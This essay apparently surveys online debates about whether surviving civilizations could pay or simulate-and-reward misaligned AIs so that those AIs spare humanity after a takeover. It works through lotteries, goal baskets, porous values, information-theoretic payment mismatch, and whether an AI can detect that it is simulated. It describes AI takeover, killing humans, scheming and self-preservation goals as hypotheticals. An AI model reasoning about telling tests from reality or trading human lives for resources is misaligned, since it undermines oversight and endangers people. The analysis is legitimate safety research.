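After the two men failed to agree in the comments, Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right. While they were settling the terms in private, Soares changed his mind and posted a correction. He now accepted that the simulators' range of possible AIs need not be much wider than the real one. The simulators could even wait for life to evolve naturally in their own territory and sample whatever AI it was about to launch. He also agreed that misaligned AIs should take the offer even if the range was wide, because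 between them they would end up controlling more of the multiverse. His one condition was that an AI must not be able to predict any difference between the goals of simulated AIs and those of real ones.

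## The case for a settlement that does not depend on the AI's goal

The lottery works only if the payers' sample resembles the AIs that actually arise. A general-purpose settlement, meaning a payment that almost any AI could use, would depend less on predicting the AI's goal. The payers might divide the payment among many possible goals, hand over raw resources, agree on terms after the AI has complied, or make things that each satisfy several goals. An AI's makers could also prepare it for such a settlement by giving it a desire that others can satisfy with few resources. These methods would still leave out some AIs.

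### A basket of goals

In a comment on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares said that branches where humanity survives might spend some stars on a mixture of the goals that a human-made AI could plausibly have. In return, people in many branches where humanity loses would get an asteroid to live on. He thought this could happen if the trade took few resources to arrange, the surviving branches gained little from their last few stars, and each side could see well enough what the other was doing.

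Whether a basket is better than a lottery depends on how an AI's satisfaction grows with what it receives. Take again a thousand equally common goals and a budget of ten planets. A basket gives each goal a hundredth of a planet in every winning branch, while a lottery gives each goal ten planets in one of every thousand winning branches. The table gives the average value of each method to an AI with one of these goals.

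| What the AI values | Basket | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Every planet equally (linear value) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every planet equally, but each goal costs the payers 0.005 planets to set up | 0.005 | almost 0.01 |
| The square root of the planets it gets in each branch | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| A hundredth of a planet in each branch, and nothing beyond that | satisfied in every winning branch | satisfied in one winning branch in 1,000 |

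Soares's first condition concerns the setup costs in the second row. Before the payers can make any paperclips, they have to find out what counts as one and build a factory. A basket incurs this cost a thousand times, which uses up five of the ten planets, while a lottery incurs it once. If setting up each goal took a hundredth of a planet, the basket would deliver nothing and the lottery would deliver 99.9% of the budget. In general, with a budget B, n goals and a setup cost F per goal, a basket delivers (B − nF)/n to each goal and a lottery delivers (B − F)/n on average.

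The basket does better when value levels off, but mostly for AIs that would have accepted a lottery anyway. Suppose the AI in the third row controls 10^20 planets in its own branch. Giving up one planet lowers the square root of that number by only 5 × 10^-11. The AI does this in only one losing branch out of a thousand, so its average loss is 5 × 10^-14. The lottery is worth about 0.003 to it on average, so if winning and losing branches have equal measure, it gains about 60 billion times as much as it gives up.

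A basket could matter more to an AI that treats very small measures as zero, because the AI would receive something in every winning branch. With 2^100 goals, however, dividing ten Earth masses equally would give each goal only about 47 milligrams, much less than the mass of a paperclip.

A basket leaves out any AI whose goal is not on the list. The payers could add goals drawn from simulated histories, but including a thousand sampled goals would only give each AI a better chance of a smaller payment. An intermediate number of goals may be the most sensible choice. At the setup cost in the table, a civilization that drew ten goals would lose only half a percent of its budget.

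### Giving the AI planets to use as it likes

Planets are a better general-purpose payment than any finished product because almost any goal that involves making something requires matter and energy. An AI can use planets much as a person uses money, so the payers don't need to know exactly what it wants to make. The simulation version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* already works this way, and Matolcsi's main limit on how the AI uses its planets is that it must not torture sentient beings.

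Giving an AI planets to use as it likes also suits some AIs that would not value a gift of paperclips. Bostrom mentions a possible paperclip maximizer that values only the paperclips it has produced itself. It would not value paperclips from a factory run by someone else, but a simulated AI of this kind could use the planets to make its own.

However, the payers can give planets only to an AI that exists in their own world. In the prediction version no such AI exists, so they would still have to make things for an absent AI. In the simulation version, the AI that receives the planets is not the one that took over elsewhere. The AI that took over gains only if it shares the simulated AI's goal or thinks it might be in a simulation itself. Handing over planets therefore removes the need to understand a goal, but the payers still have to choose which AIs to simulate.

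Soares described a simpler arrangement for AIs that the payers can actually meet. If an AI had taken over another planet in their own universe, the payers could buy its makers from it for one star and settle them around a second, instead of hiding and testing the AI. A star is useful to nearly any AI, and this one already has territory, so the payers don't need to host it. However, the arrangement doesn't help people in other branches, and the AI may have kept only scans of its makers.

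An AI that comes out of a simulation needs a host. One commenter under Matolcsi's post divided the cost of each simulation into the reward and the cost of running the simulated world and treating everyone in it decently afterward. If Matolcsi could not fill the simulations with unconscious stand-ins, he would give the simulated humans an afterlife, so each simulation might leave the payers with billions of people to look after.

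The payers also need to keep the AI from taking more than its ten planets. Before they reveal themselves, they check that it has bound itself and its successors never to harm the humans on its Earth. But that promise doesn't cover the payers, so the AI could keep it and still try to seize their territory. The payers would need a separate guarantee, and they would be in a strong position to get one, since the AI would hold ten planets in the middle of a civilization with galaxies and far more capable AIs. Bostrom considered a similar problem in 2014, when he asked how one civilization might combine instructions from many alien AIs. He suggested keeping the AIs in secure, separate compartments while they negotiated a joint plan. Payers hosting several AIs could do the same and let them trade planets with one another.

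Every restriction makes the planets less valuable to the AI, and another commenter warned that the loss might be large. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, and with equal measure on both sides, the AI should still accept as long as a restricted planet is worth more than a tenth of an unrestricted one. Below that, the payers would have to offer more planets or relax the rules.

### Agreeing on the terms afterward

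Some AIs will want things that the payers won't permit on any planet. Matolcsi proposes promising them a negotiation. If the simulated AI binds itself to leave its humans alone, the payers will reveal themselves and try to agree with it on something that they find morally acceptable and that it considers as good as getting its way on ten planets. In his example, an AI that wants to hunt foxes gets thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. This should satisfy the AI if it values hunting robots at least a third as much as hunting real foxes.

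This is the only point in the scheme where the AI can explain what it wants, which avoids the problem in Soares's example of an AI that has to guess what a human means by "diamond". The AI might exaggerate its dislike of robot foxes, but a civilization able to read its mind could check.

The weak point is that the AI has to bind itself before it hears the offer, and by then the payers already have what they asked for. They could offer very little, and the AI could not take back its promise. Their reason not to is that they want to influence AIs in other branches, which are trying to predict how payers of this kind behave. If payers routinely cheated the simulated AIs, a good predictor would expect it, and the people in the losing branches would be worse off. This restrains the payers only if they still care about those people, and the same doubt applied to whether they would pay at all.

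Matolcsi extends the promise to goals that he hasn't thought of. An AI with an unfamiliar goal, he argues, should assume that the simulators "probably figured out a reward policy" that makes sparing people worthwhile. The payers could then publish a general promise and work out the details for each AI that complied. An AI would have good reason to believe them if it could imagine a reward that they would be willing to give, but otherwise the promise would give it no reason to comply.

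### Goods that serve several goals

The payers could also look for a single thing that several AIs want. Matolcsi mentions objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. Bostrom imagines someone who knows that the world's value depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but isn't sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one meaning at random gives an even chance of a world with no value. Making things that do both would be better, even if they do each a little less well.

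Suppose each of k different AIs values a planet full of some compromise object at a fraction e of a planet full of its ideal object. Dividing a planet equally among their goals gives each AI 1/k of a planet, while the compromise gives each the equivalent of e planets. The compromise is better whenever e is greater than 1/k, and it multiplies the value of the payment by ke. For example, if the payers had ten planets for an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants corkscrews, and a combined object was 80% as good as the real thing for both, each would get the equivalent of eight planets instead of five. With a thousand AIs, an object only 1% as good as each AI's ideal would multiply the value of the payment by ten.

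The gain depends on goals that can be satisfied approximately. An AI that wants one exact molecular arrangement gets nothing from a compromise, so e is zero whatever the design. Goals that require the same atoms in different places conflict completely, and the payers can at best divide the material.

### A goal shared by everyone

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes that the cooperating agents share a goal instead of a product. This idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. It starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each may reply C, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or D, which adds $5 to their own. A player earns more by replying D, whatever the others do. But if all twenty reply D they get $5 each,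 and if all reply C they get $38 each.

If the players know that they think alike, a player who cooperates has reason to expect the others to cooperate too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to a multiverse containing many agents who think in similar ways but have different values. In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can increase its own utility by 1 if it keeps reducing suffering, or increase the utility of agents elsewhere by 100 if it creates a flourishing society. Some of those agents face the reverse choice in worlds full of suffering. If the agent helps them, it has reason to think that they will help it.

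Oesterheld argues that to benefit most, cooperating agents should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each agent an equal gain from the compromise. An agent doesn't have to help the same agents that help it, because its benefits can come from others who reason the same way.

A misaligned AI that adopted this function would weigh its makers' strong wish to live against the small loss of giving up one planet, and would leave Earth alone. A winning civilization that adopted it would put some of its resources toward what such AIs want. Neither would have to agree on terms with the other or even predict the other in detail.

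But someone has to choose the weights, and small changes to them can have huge effects. Suppose one AI values paperclips linearly, another values corkscrews linearly, and the payers can make either equally easily. If the first AI has a weight of 0.51 and the second 0.49, all the planets go to paperclips. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good under the formula, so the payers need some other way to choose one.

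The weights also determine how much the payers keep. Suppose they own 10^20 planets and value owning x planets at ln(x). If each planet spent on AI goals adds w to the sum, the sum is greatest when the payers keep 1/w planets. With w at 10^-20, they keep everything. With w at 10^-10, they keep ten billion and give away the rest, which is nearly all of them. Requiring equal gains should rule out such lopsided results, but to calculate them, the payers have to know what the other agents value and how to compare one agent's utility with another's. Oesterheld acknowledges that such comparisons are difficult.

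He lists knowable values as a precondition for cooperation and argues that "at least weak evidence" about them is available. His best methods are evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution, which seem better suited to other evolved civilizations than to an AI whose goal is a by-product of its training. When we don't know what distant agents want, he recommends actions that many value systems would approve of, such as promoting moral pluralism and reflection. He also recommends making sure that our descendants, who will be better at working out what those agents want, take up this kind of cooperation. For misaligned AIs, this second recommendation would mean leaving the winning civilization to work out what the AIs want.

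The scheme excludes agents that don't care what happens in our part of the multiverse. It may also exclude AIs that reason very differently from people, because a human decision to cooperate would be no evidence about what they will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the 2017 paper, says in its *Overview* of this research that the subject is not one of its current priorities. The *Overview* lists work up to 2025.

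### Preparing the AI in advance

Bostrom suggested that developers who don't know how to give an AI good values could at least give it a desire that other civilizations can satisfy using very few resources. Those civilizations would then have something to offer the AI, whatever else it wanted. He called such a desire a porous value because, like a sponge, it takes up a lot of space but leaves plenty of room for other things.

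His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, roughly the region of space observable from one place. A cookie is a small object that is easy to make, such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI cannot put cookies in regions it cannot reach, but the superintelligences that live there can. Each builds one, and in return the AI gives them some influence over what it does. Those that care about people could use their influence to have the AI help its makers.

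Bostrom combines this wish with the AI's main goal in a formula. Leaving out a very small extra term, and provided that U1 is not negative, it is

U = U1(1 + γU2).

U1 is how well the AI achieves its main goal, which may be making paperclips. U2 is the fraction of other AIs that build a cookie, and γ determines how much the cookies matter. Suppose the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, γ is 0.1, and no other AI would build a cookie without a trade. Getting 1% of them to build one raises U by one part in a thousand, so the AI should be willing to give up to 10^8 galaxies in exchange. (Bostrom's figure is 10^9, ten times what his formula gives.) He then supposes that the other AIs capture only 1% of these gains, that only 1% of them are at all friendly to humans, and that human-friendly values account for only 1% of the decision power among those. People would still get a hundred galaxies, or a thousand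 by Bostrom's figure.

The buyers don't need to know the AI's main goal, but they do have to guess which cookie to make. Bostrom wants a recipe that a superintelligence could narrow down but a human-level civilization could not. He says a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10^24) different cookies if each cost no more than a floppy disk. At about 20 grams a disk, they would weigh roughly a quarter as much as the Moon. Even 2^100 of them would weigh only about 4,000 times as much as the Earth, whereas paying ten planets to each of 2^100 AIs would take about 1.3 × 10^31 planets. When each payment takes so little material, the buyers can cover an enormous number of possibilities without knowing which is right.

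The trade can fail if too many others build cookies or too many AIs want them. The AI has a fixed amount of influence to give away, so if very many others build cookies, each one's share falls until it is worth no more than the resources used to make the cookie. Bostrom suggests that the AI should care only about cookies made by some number of its nearest neighbors. If many AIs want cookies, the one our AI wants might get built anyway, and our AI would then have no reason to give anything in return. Bostrom would therefore have it count only cookies made specifically to trade with it. He also found that counting the fraction of AIs that build cookies would encourage an AI to copy itself to increase its share, so he would count only AIs that arose independently.

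He considered and rejected a cookie that only AIs from human-like civilizations could guess, a file containing the human genome. In a small universe, probably no other species would share our DNA, so nobody could guess the file. In a very large one, so many AIs would want so many different genomes that almost any genome file would satisfy one of them, and the cookie would not single out anybody.

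A more basic difficulty with the scheme is giving an AI the wish for cookies in distant regions of space. Soares wrote in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the hard part of training is getting an AI to pursue "some world-property of your choosing", and this wish requires doing that. A cookie is much easier to define than human welfare, so the wish may be easier to install, but an accident of training could distort it too. The makers also have to install it before the AI takes over. A winning civilization cannot add a porous value to an AI that has already won elsewhere, so the method can reach only AIs whose makers planned for defeat.

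### Goals that the payers cannot satisfy

An AI may want something that exists only in its own world. A commenter on Matolcsi's post worried that the trade might come down to a single object, because "Everybody wants to eat Earth." Matolcsi replied that most AIs would have no special use for Earth, so distant planets could replace it. He conceded that an AI that cared deeply about doing something with Earth in particular would be a hard case, but expected such AIs to be relatively rare.

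An AI that especially valued Earth would need a larger payment to give it up. If Earth were worth a million ordinary planets to the AI, payers who controlled a galaxy could still offer it more. But no payment would be enough if the AI thought that nothing elsewhere could make up for losing Earth.

A simulated AI might also want to do something to the humans in its simulation. Granting that wish would take away those people's freedom, which the payers won't allow. If the humans were actors or unconscious stand-ins, the AI might lose interest when it found out. In either case, the payers would have to offer it something quite different from what it wanted.

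Greenblatt raised the possibility that an AI might value the future less the further off it is. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about 1% of what it valued by waiting a year. That is a million times Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss for a patient AI. If sparing people delayed the AI by a year and the two groups of branches had equal measure, the payers would have to offer more than 1% of their universe.

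Matolcsi thinks that an AI trained on human data could easily end up with strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. Some of these would be strange but harmless, such as wanting to fill space with rats on heroin, and he would treat them like a preference for paperclips. Others would make it an atrocity to give the AI ten planets. In the worst cases, he would try to bargain for much more than Earth's safety. If a simulated AI committed never to do the things the simulators found most objectionable, they could give it "quite a lot of stuff" in return. Even a total utilitarian might favor that deal, because the alternative could be a universe full of suffering. But an AI that saw no acceptable substitute for those things would expect nothing from the simulators and would have no reason to spare anyone.

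### Different terms for AIs with limited goals

Planets are a poor reward for an AI that wants only to survive, to protect its reward signal (the score that its training taught it to maximize) or to finish some large but bounded task. Matolcsi would instead offer such an AI a better chance of getting what it wants if it builds a successor aligned with humanity and hands power to that successor. The AI could design the successor to protect it and leave it enough room to finish its task.

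A simulated AI that handed over power would be certain to survive or complete its task. One that kept power but spared the people on Earth would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most 25%. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of being in a simulation, and that if its world is real, it will certainly survive if it keeps power and has a 90% chance of surviving under a successor. Its overall chance of survival is 95% if it hands over power, 75% if it keeps power and spares people, and at most 62.5% if it harms them. With these figures, handing over power is the best choice whenever the chance of being in a simulation is above one in six.

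Matolcsi leaves even the worst-behaved AI some chance of survival because he wants every AI to gain from being created and does not want the offer to be a threat. Whether the offer is a threat depends on how the AI counts its copies. Suppose one real AI is certain to survive and nine simulated copies each have a 25% chance. An AI that cares about the total number of survivors expects 3.25, up from one without the simulations. But an AI that cares about the average chance of survival sees it fall from 100% to 32.5%. Soares argued that this second kind of AI would see the simulations as a threat and ignore them.

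Paying only AIs that take over could also encourage takeovers. Matolcsi adds a rule to prevent this. If a highly capable AI in a simulation decides not to scheme and lets its makers train it to be aligned, the payers will save a copy of it from before its values changed. They will later revive the copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took power and then gave it up.

Matolcsi was less sure that real AIs would hand over power. An AI with limited goals could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own early life and grant survival to every copy. He did not know whether it would prefer this to trusting a successor. Greenblatt pointed out that other civilizations could also make offers to the AI, and that they would outbid one another until nobody could get its universe for a small offer. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan was likely to fail, but kept it in case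 it worked for some AI. Asking such an AI only to leave people alive on Earth remains much easier.

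## How closely the payments must match the AIs that really arise

A lottery, a basket of goals and a set of simulations are all ways of dividing the payers' resources among possible AIs. If the division matches how often each kind of AI takes over, the number of kinds does not affect the bargain. No payer could match it exactly, so whether the bargain works depends on how much error it can tolerate. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that the error would be enormous. Matolcsi thought the error would not matter as long as the AI was just as ignorant as the payers.

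### Real gas and plausible gas

Soares's argument starts with a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 particles, that somebody squeezed into the corner of a chamber and then released. Long afterward, the gas fills the chamber evenly. Anyone who measures its pressure and temperature can make up an arrangement of particles that fits the measurements. But if the laws of physics ran backward, the real particles would all return to the corner, which almost no made-up arrangement would do.

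If the corner was a thousandth of the chamber, each particle now has a thousand times as much room, which adds about ten bits of uncertainty about its position. For the whole mole that comes to about 6 × 10^24 bits, so only one in 2^(6 × 10^24) of the plausible arrangements could have come from the corner.

Soares thinks that history spreads out in a similar way. He pictures the branches with appreciable measure as thin, wiggly curves all over a disk. Payers can easily pick a point on the disk and draw a believable curve through it, but that curve will almost always miss the real ones, so they will reward an AI that never took over anywhere.

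Simulating a little of the past would not help much, because the gas was almost as spread out ten minutes ago as it is now. Payers who start their simulated history in 1900 still have to make up a plausible 1900. Soares thought they would have to start from something like the big bang to match the real distribution. He guessed that a civilization using a ten-millionth of its universe on the problem might end up 50 bits away from that distribution, and he called even that very generous. He could easily imagine 1,000 bits, but said he was very uncertain.

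### What each bit costs

Let p be the share of misaligned AIs that have a particular goal, and q the share of the payers' budget that goes to that goal. The excess bits, d = log2(p/q), are the number of times p must be halved to reach q. If an eighth of the misaligned AIs have a goal that gets a 64th of the budget, d is 3.

The bargain works for an AI with that goal if W·b·q is greater than L·p·c, with b for the payers' spending and c for the AI's loss. Rearranged, the condition is

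b > (L/W) · c · 2^d.

Each excess bit doubles the budget the payers need. The table shows how many excess bits a budget can cover if winning and losing branches have equal measure. The middle column assumes that the AI loses only one Earth's worth of matter, from a universe with enough for 3 × 10^28 Earths. The last column uses Matolcsi's upper figure for the AI's loss from a year's delay, a hundred-millionth of its universe.

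| Share of their universe that the payers spend | Bits absorbed if the AI gives up one planet | Bits absorbed if it gives up a hundred-millionth of its universe |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-millionth | about 71 | about 3 |
| A thousandth | about 85 | about 17 |
| Everything | about 95 | about 27 |

What the AI gives up matters more here than how generous the payers are. With 50 excess bits, the payers would need about 11 million universes to make up for a year's delay, but only one part in 27 trillion of their own universe to make up for the loss of a planet. With 1,000 excess bits, they would not have enough resources for either payment.

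Soares measured the shortfall in bits, each of which halves what the payers can buy. A universe contains about 2^75 stars, so payers who are more than 75 bits short can't buy even one star with everything they own. He supposed that one in a billion branches survives, which adds 30 bits, and that 50 bits of mismatch remain. At 80 bits in total, the payers' whole universe would buy 1/32 of a star for each losing branch.

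His arithmetic is right, but a 32nd of the Sun still weighs as much as 10,000 Earths. An AI that gave up only one planet should gladly accept that, if the survivors spent everything. If they spent a ten-millionth, it would get a thousandth of a planet and refuse. And if the AI had to give up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare people, the survival rate alone would make the deal fail, because the payers would need ten universes even if their payments matched the real AIs' values perfectly.

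### Variety is free, but error is not

Suppose 2^100 goals are equally common among the real AIs. If payers divide their budget evenly among exactly those goals, they have no excess bits. If, for each real goal, they also include seven plausible goals that never arise, they divide the budget among 2^103 goals and waste seven-eighths of it. Each real goal then gets one-eighth of the payment it would otherwise have received, which is an excess of 3 bits.

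Now suppose there are only two goals. Paperclip maximizers make up 99.9% of the real AIs and obelisk makers the other 0.1%, but the payers guess the reverse. The paperclip maximizers get a thousandth of the budget and are about 10 bits short. The payers do worse here than they did with 2^100 goals and a fairly good guess.

The average of d over the real AIs is a standard quantity called the relative entropy of the two distributions:

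D = Σ p_i · log2(p_i/q_i).

The relative entropy is zero if the payments match the real AIs exactly, and otherwise positive. It differs from the cross-entropy, which also includes the variety of the real AIs. In the example with 2^103 goals, the relative entropy is 3 bits and the cross-entropy is 103. Soares was inconsistent about which he meant. He first described the shortfall as the extra entropy in the payers' model compared with the real distribution, which is the right measure for a case like the gas. Later in the thread he said that the payers' buying power fell exponentially with the cross-entropy. By that measure, variety among the real AIs would also reduce buying power, and 103 bits is more than any budget in the table can absorb.

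The average shortfall can also mislead. Suppose the payers give nine-tenths of the real AIs almost exactly what their frequency calls for, and the other tenth a billionth of what theirs calls for. The average shortfall is again about 3 bits. If the budget could make up for a shortfall of only one bit, nine in ten AIs would accept, whereas none would if every AI were 3 bits short. If the payers left out a goal, the average would become infinite, but only the AIs with that goal would have a reason to refuse.

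Payers who are unsure how AIs acquire their goals can hedge by splitting their budget among rival theories, and the total they need can still be small. Suppose they split it equally among a thousand theories, one of which is exactly right. Every goal then gets at least a thousandth of what the right theory alone would have given it, a shortfall of at most 10 bits. At Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay, they would need to spend just over a hundred-thousandth of their universe instead of just over a hundred-millionth. The hedge fails if every theory on the list is badly wrong, which is roughly what Soares expected.

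### Matching goals instead of histories

Soares's comparison is about complete histories, but someone paying a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to know its history. In the same way, a made-up arrangement of the gas's particles gets every position wrong and still has the right pressure.

Suppose there are four possible histories, two that lead to AIs that want paperclips and two that lead to AIs that want obelisks. Only one history of each kind ever happens, and those two are equally common. The payers can't tell which are real, so they give each of the four a quarter of the budget. Each real history therefore gets half the share that would match its frequency, a shortfall of one bit. But the payers still spend half the budget on paperclips and half on obelisks, which exactly matches how common the two kinds of AI are. The paperclips made for the false history are worth just as much to the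 real paperclip maximizer.

This holds in general. For any group of histories with total real frequency P and total payment share Q,

Σ p_h · log2(p_h/q_h) ≥ P · log2(P/Q),

where the sum runs over the histories in the group. Mathematicians call this the log-sum inequality. It means that sorting histories by the goal they lead to can never increase the relative entropy, and may reduce it a great deal. A civilization that is 1,000 bits away from the real histories might be 1,000 bits away from the real goals, or it might match them perfectly.

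The result depends on what kinds of errors the payers' invented histories contain. Small errors shouldn't matter much if an AI's goal depends mainly on broad conditions that the payers can reproduce, such as the methods people use to train it. Even if the goal depends on accidents, invented accidents could produce each goal about as often as real ones do. But if all the simulations shared a mistaken assumption about how training works, they could produce the wrong goals every time. An AI might also want something that exists only in its own history, such as endless copies of one document from its training data, and that goal would be as hard to guess as the history.

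Soares also asked how the payers could know that our civilization had died, rather than some other plausible one. They don't need to know if the AI values its goal in every branch, because paperclips made in winning branches then give every paperclip maximizer a reason to spare its makers, whoever they are.

### What the AI can tell about itself

The budget formula applies to an AI that knows how common its goal is and how much the payers spend on it. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would know neither.

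A small example shows why ignorance helps. Suppose there are four possible goals, but only one ever arises and the payers don't know which. Each winning civilization picks one of the four at random, simulates a takeover by an AI with that goal, and spends b on rewarding it. Winning and losing branches have equal measure, and b is twice c.

- An AI that knew its goal was the real one would give up c in the losing branches. In return it would get b in a quarter of the winning branches, which is worth only half of c, so it would refuse.
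- An AI that could not tell would weigh four equally likely cases. It gives up c in one of them and nothing in the other three, because no AI with those goals ever really takes over. On average it gives up a quarter of c and gets back half of c, so it would accept.

The mismatch remains. The AI that really took over would have done better to refuse, and the AIs that exist only in simulations receive most of the benefit. But none of these AIs knows whether it is in a simulation.

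The same reasoning doesn't work as well if the payers only make predictions. An AI that has taken over then knows that its goal really arises, because nobody is simulating AIs with goals that don't arise. It would accept only if it were updateless, so the simulations do matter for AIs that aren't.

One commenter objected that an AI with good starting beliefs should be able to tell whether it was the kind of AI that would really exist. Soares thought the payers could handle the obvious cases by discarding any simulated AI that could work out from its own nature that it was simulated.

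Another commenter, dxu, made the objection more precise by imagining the AI as a Solomonoff inductor. This is an idealized reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One kind of program models the quantum multiverse and reads off what an observer sees in one branch. A program that produces the same observations from inside a simulation has to model the multiverse, choose a branch with a spacefaring civilization and locate one simulation within it. The extra step makes the program longer, so the reasoner would conclude that it was probably not in a simulation.

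dxu did not think there would be enough programs of the second kind to make up for their length. Simulations come later in history, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from, and few of those branches would contain a simulation that matched the AI's observations exactly.

Matolcsi thought the description of an AI on Earth and the description of one in a simulation were equally long. The first has to specify a branch, the planet Earth, and the AI's time and place, while the second has to specify a branch, the server's planet, and the AI's time and place in the simulation. He said the payers could settle the matter by letting real life evolve on a distant planet, since Earth should not be shorter to describe than another planet. Soares answered that this would be right only if there were a single simulation the payers could run, and returned to his penalty of N bits for choosing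 among 2^N simulations.

Matolcsi's earlier answer applies here too, because picking out one real history also takes bits. If a reasoner could calculate both probabilities, the bits needed for each would mostly cancel, leaving only the excess. With s simulated takeovers for each real one, its odds of being simulated would be s to 2^d, where d is the number of excess bits, now counted over everything it can observe and not just its goal. With a hundred simulations for each real takeover and 3 excess bits, the odds are about 12 to 1 that it is simulated. With 50 excess bits, they are about 1 to 11 trillion.

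Sorting histories by goal doesn't help payers who want an ideal reasoner to doubt that it is real, because the reasoner would use every detail of its surroundings as evidence and the payers would have to get all of them right. But an AI that was certain it was real might still accept the bargain if it cared about every branch, since the payers would then have to match only its goal.

Soares also tried to explain how an AI with limited computing power could trust that it was in an orderly part of the multiverse, even though it can't check by calculating its history from the big bang. He compared this to an old puzzle about Boltzmann brains, which are minds assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories. He thinks a mind should dismiss the possibility that it is one, because an orderly past explains its experience much more simply than a random arrangement that has to be described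 piece by piece. Every AI that the payers might think of would reason in this way, and those that were wrong would do no harm because they wouldn't exist.

He called this step an inelegant hack and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had a proper theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason. The step also doesn't separate real AIs from simulated ones, because the payers' simulated AIs exist too and would be just as confident as the real ones that their surroundings had a simple explanation.

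### Soares's concession and the challenge to it

Matolcsi could not follow much of this and suggested the $100 bet that led Soares to change his mind.

Soares now thought that he had confused two kinds of uncertainty. The payers may have no idea which of a vast number of histories to simulate, but whichever one they choose runs on a real computer in a branch with plenty of measure. So the simulated AI is on one of the curves, not in the empty part of the disk.

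The four-goal example shows why he also stopped thinking the trade would fail if the simulated AIs varied widely. In terms of the budget formula, his one remaining condition was that an AI must not be able to estimate d for its own goal.

dxu was not convinced. If the payers think an enormous number of histories are possible and simulate only a few, then almost none of those histories exist as simulations anywhere. An ideal reasoner in a real history could ask whether any simulators had produced exactly what it saw. If the answer was no, it would correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation. dxu also expected most simulations that somebody actually ran to be noticeably different from reality, so an AI that found nothing odd about its surroundings would have evidence that they were real. The commenter admitted that this relied on a reasoner able to distinguish a very good simulation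 from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, and was open to correction on whether the argument applied to ordinary AIs.

Soares partly agreed. He thought even another superintelligence would find it hard to fool a superintelligence in this way, unless the simulators interfered with its internal checks. Such interference would strain the trade and come close to being a threat. If the simulators couldn't fool it, he said, their purchasing power would drop dramatically. But he thought this mostly didn't matter, since they could still use the AIs that real aliens built.

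This objection applies less to the proposal than the exchange suggests, because Matolcsi wants the AI to commit itself while it is still young. He also counts any serious attempt to test the simulation hypothesis before it commits as a breach of the rules, including running computations that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. An AI that tested first would do no better than one that refused outright, since either would lose the ten planets if it was simulated and could take Earth if it was real. What matters is therefore how much the AI can work out without testing. Matolcsi doubts that it could work out much, since it would not know how much computing power the simulators had, or even whether their world had the same physics as its own.

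Soares still thinks the arrangement amounts to selling people, or copies of them, to aliens that the AI meets in space. He conceded only that a larger share of the buyers than he had implied would be honoring an agreement rather than acting on a whim. Matolcsi still wants the payers to run some artificial simulations as well, so that an AI that eventually finds no friendly aliens within its reach would still have some evidence that civilizations reward AIs in simulations.

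### A young AI is also a poor predictor

A young AI is easier to fool, but it is also worse at predicting what the payers will do. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during its takeover and just afterward, when it may not yet be very good at prediction.

The bargain could survive considerable doubt about whether the payers would keep their word, if that were the only problem. Turchin suggested that a young AI would put the chance at 50%, which would make an offer of ten planets worth five, still a good deal for the AI. In the budget formula, a 50% chance uses one bit and a 1% chance uses almost seven. Payers who spent a ten-millionth of their universe to make up for an AI's loss of a hundred-millionth would have about three bits available, so the AI would have to think them at least 10% likely to pay, even if they had matched its goal perfectly.

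Greenblatt had a more serious worry, that the AI may predict too poorly for its early choices to depend on what the payers would really do. In that case the payers gain nothing by paying, because the AI will spare people or kill them regardless. The AI may also realize this and expect no payment. He thought a binding, well-specified commitment by humans might solve this, since the AI would only need to know about the commitment. For this to help people in our own branch, survivors in other branches would also need to have made similar commitments.

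Matolcsi wrote his post partly to provide this kind of evidence, hoping that an AI would read it and conclude that other civilizations had made similar plans. He also thought that guessing what simulators would reward was much like predicting which actions would earn approval, which the AI had already learned to do in training. He expected it to be harder, though, because the AI had never dealt with the simulators. That training might help the AI work out what to do for a reward, but it gives the AI little reason to think that anyone will pay.

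Another commenter suggested that the AI could leave people alive until it was able to model the payers properly, then kill them if the trade turned out not to work. The reply was that the AI would bear most of its expected loss before that point. At Matolcsi's upper figure, a year's delay would lose it as much matter as 3 × 10^20 Earths. After the delay, killing everyone would gain the AI one more planet, and even a very uncertain payment might be enough to stop it. The payers need to persuade it during the first year, when it is least able to predict them.

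## Which surviving civilizations would know enough, and how many they would have to pay for

The calculations so far have treated all the winning branches as one group of payers, but survivors differ in how much history they share with the people who lost. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares described a trade-off. Survivors who split from our branch recently would know almost exactly which AI we were building and would care about its victims as versions of themselves, but if we lost, very few of them won. Survivors who split off long ago could have much more measure, but they would know less about our AI and have many more lost populations to pay for.

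Soares expects few survivors among the branches that split from ours recently, because a 50% estimate of humanity's chances doesn't imply that half of those branches survive. Someone might give that estimate because they don't know whether making AI safe is easy enough for a civilization to succeed even if it handles the problem clumsily. The answer is a fact about computer science, so it is the same in every nearby branch. If the problem is too hard for us, it is also too hard for nearly all of our neighbors. Soares would therefore ask how far back in time one has to go before a modest number of lucky quantum coin tosses could have produced a civilization able to solve it.

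### From the last weeks to other species

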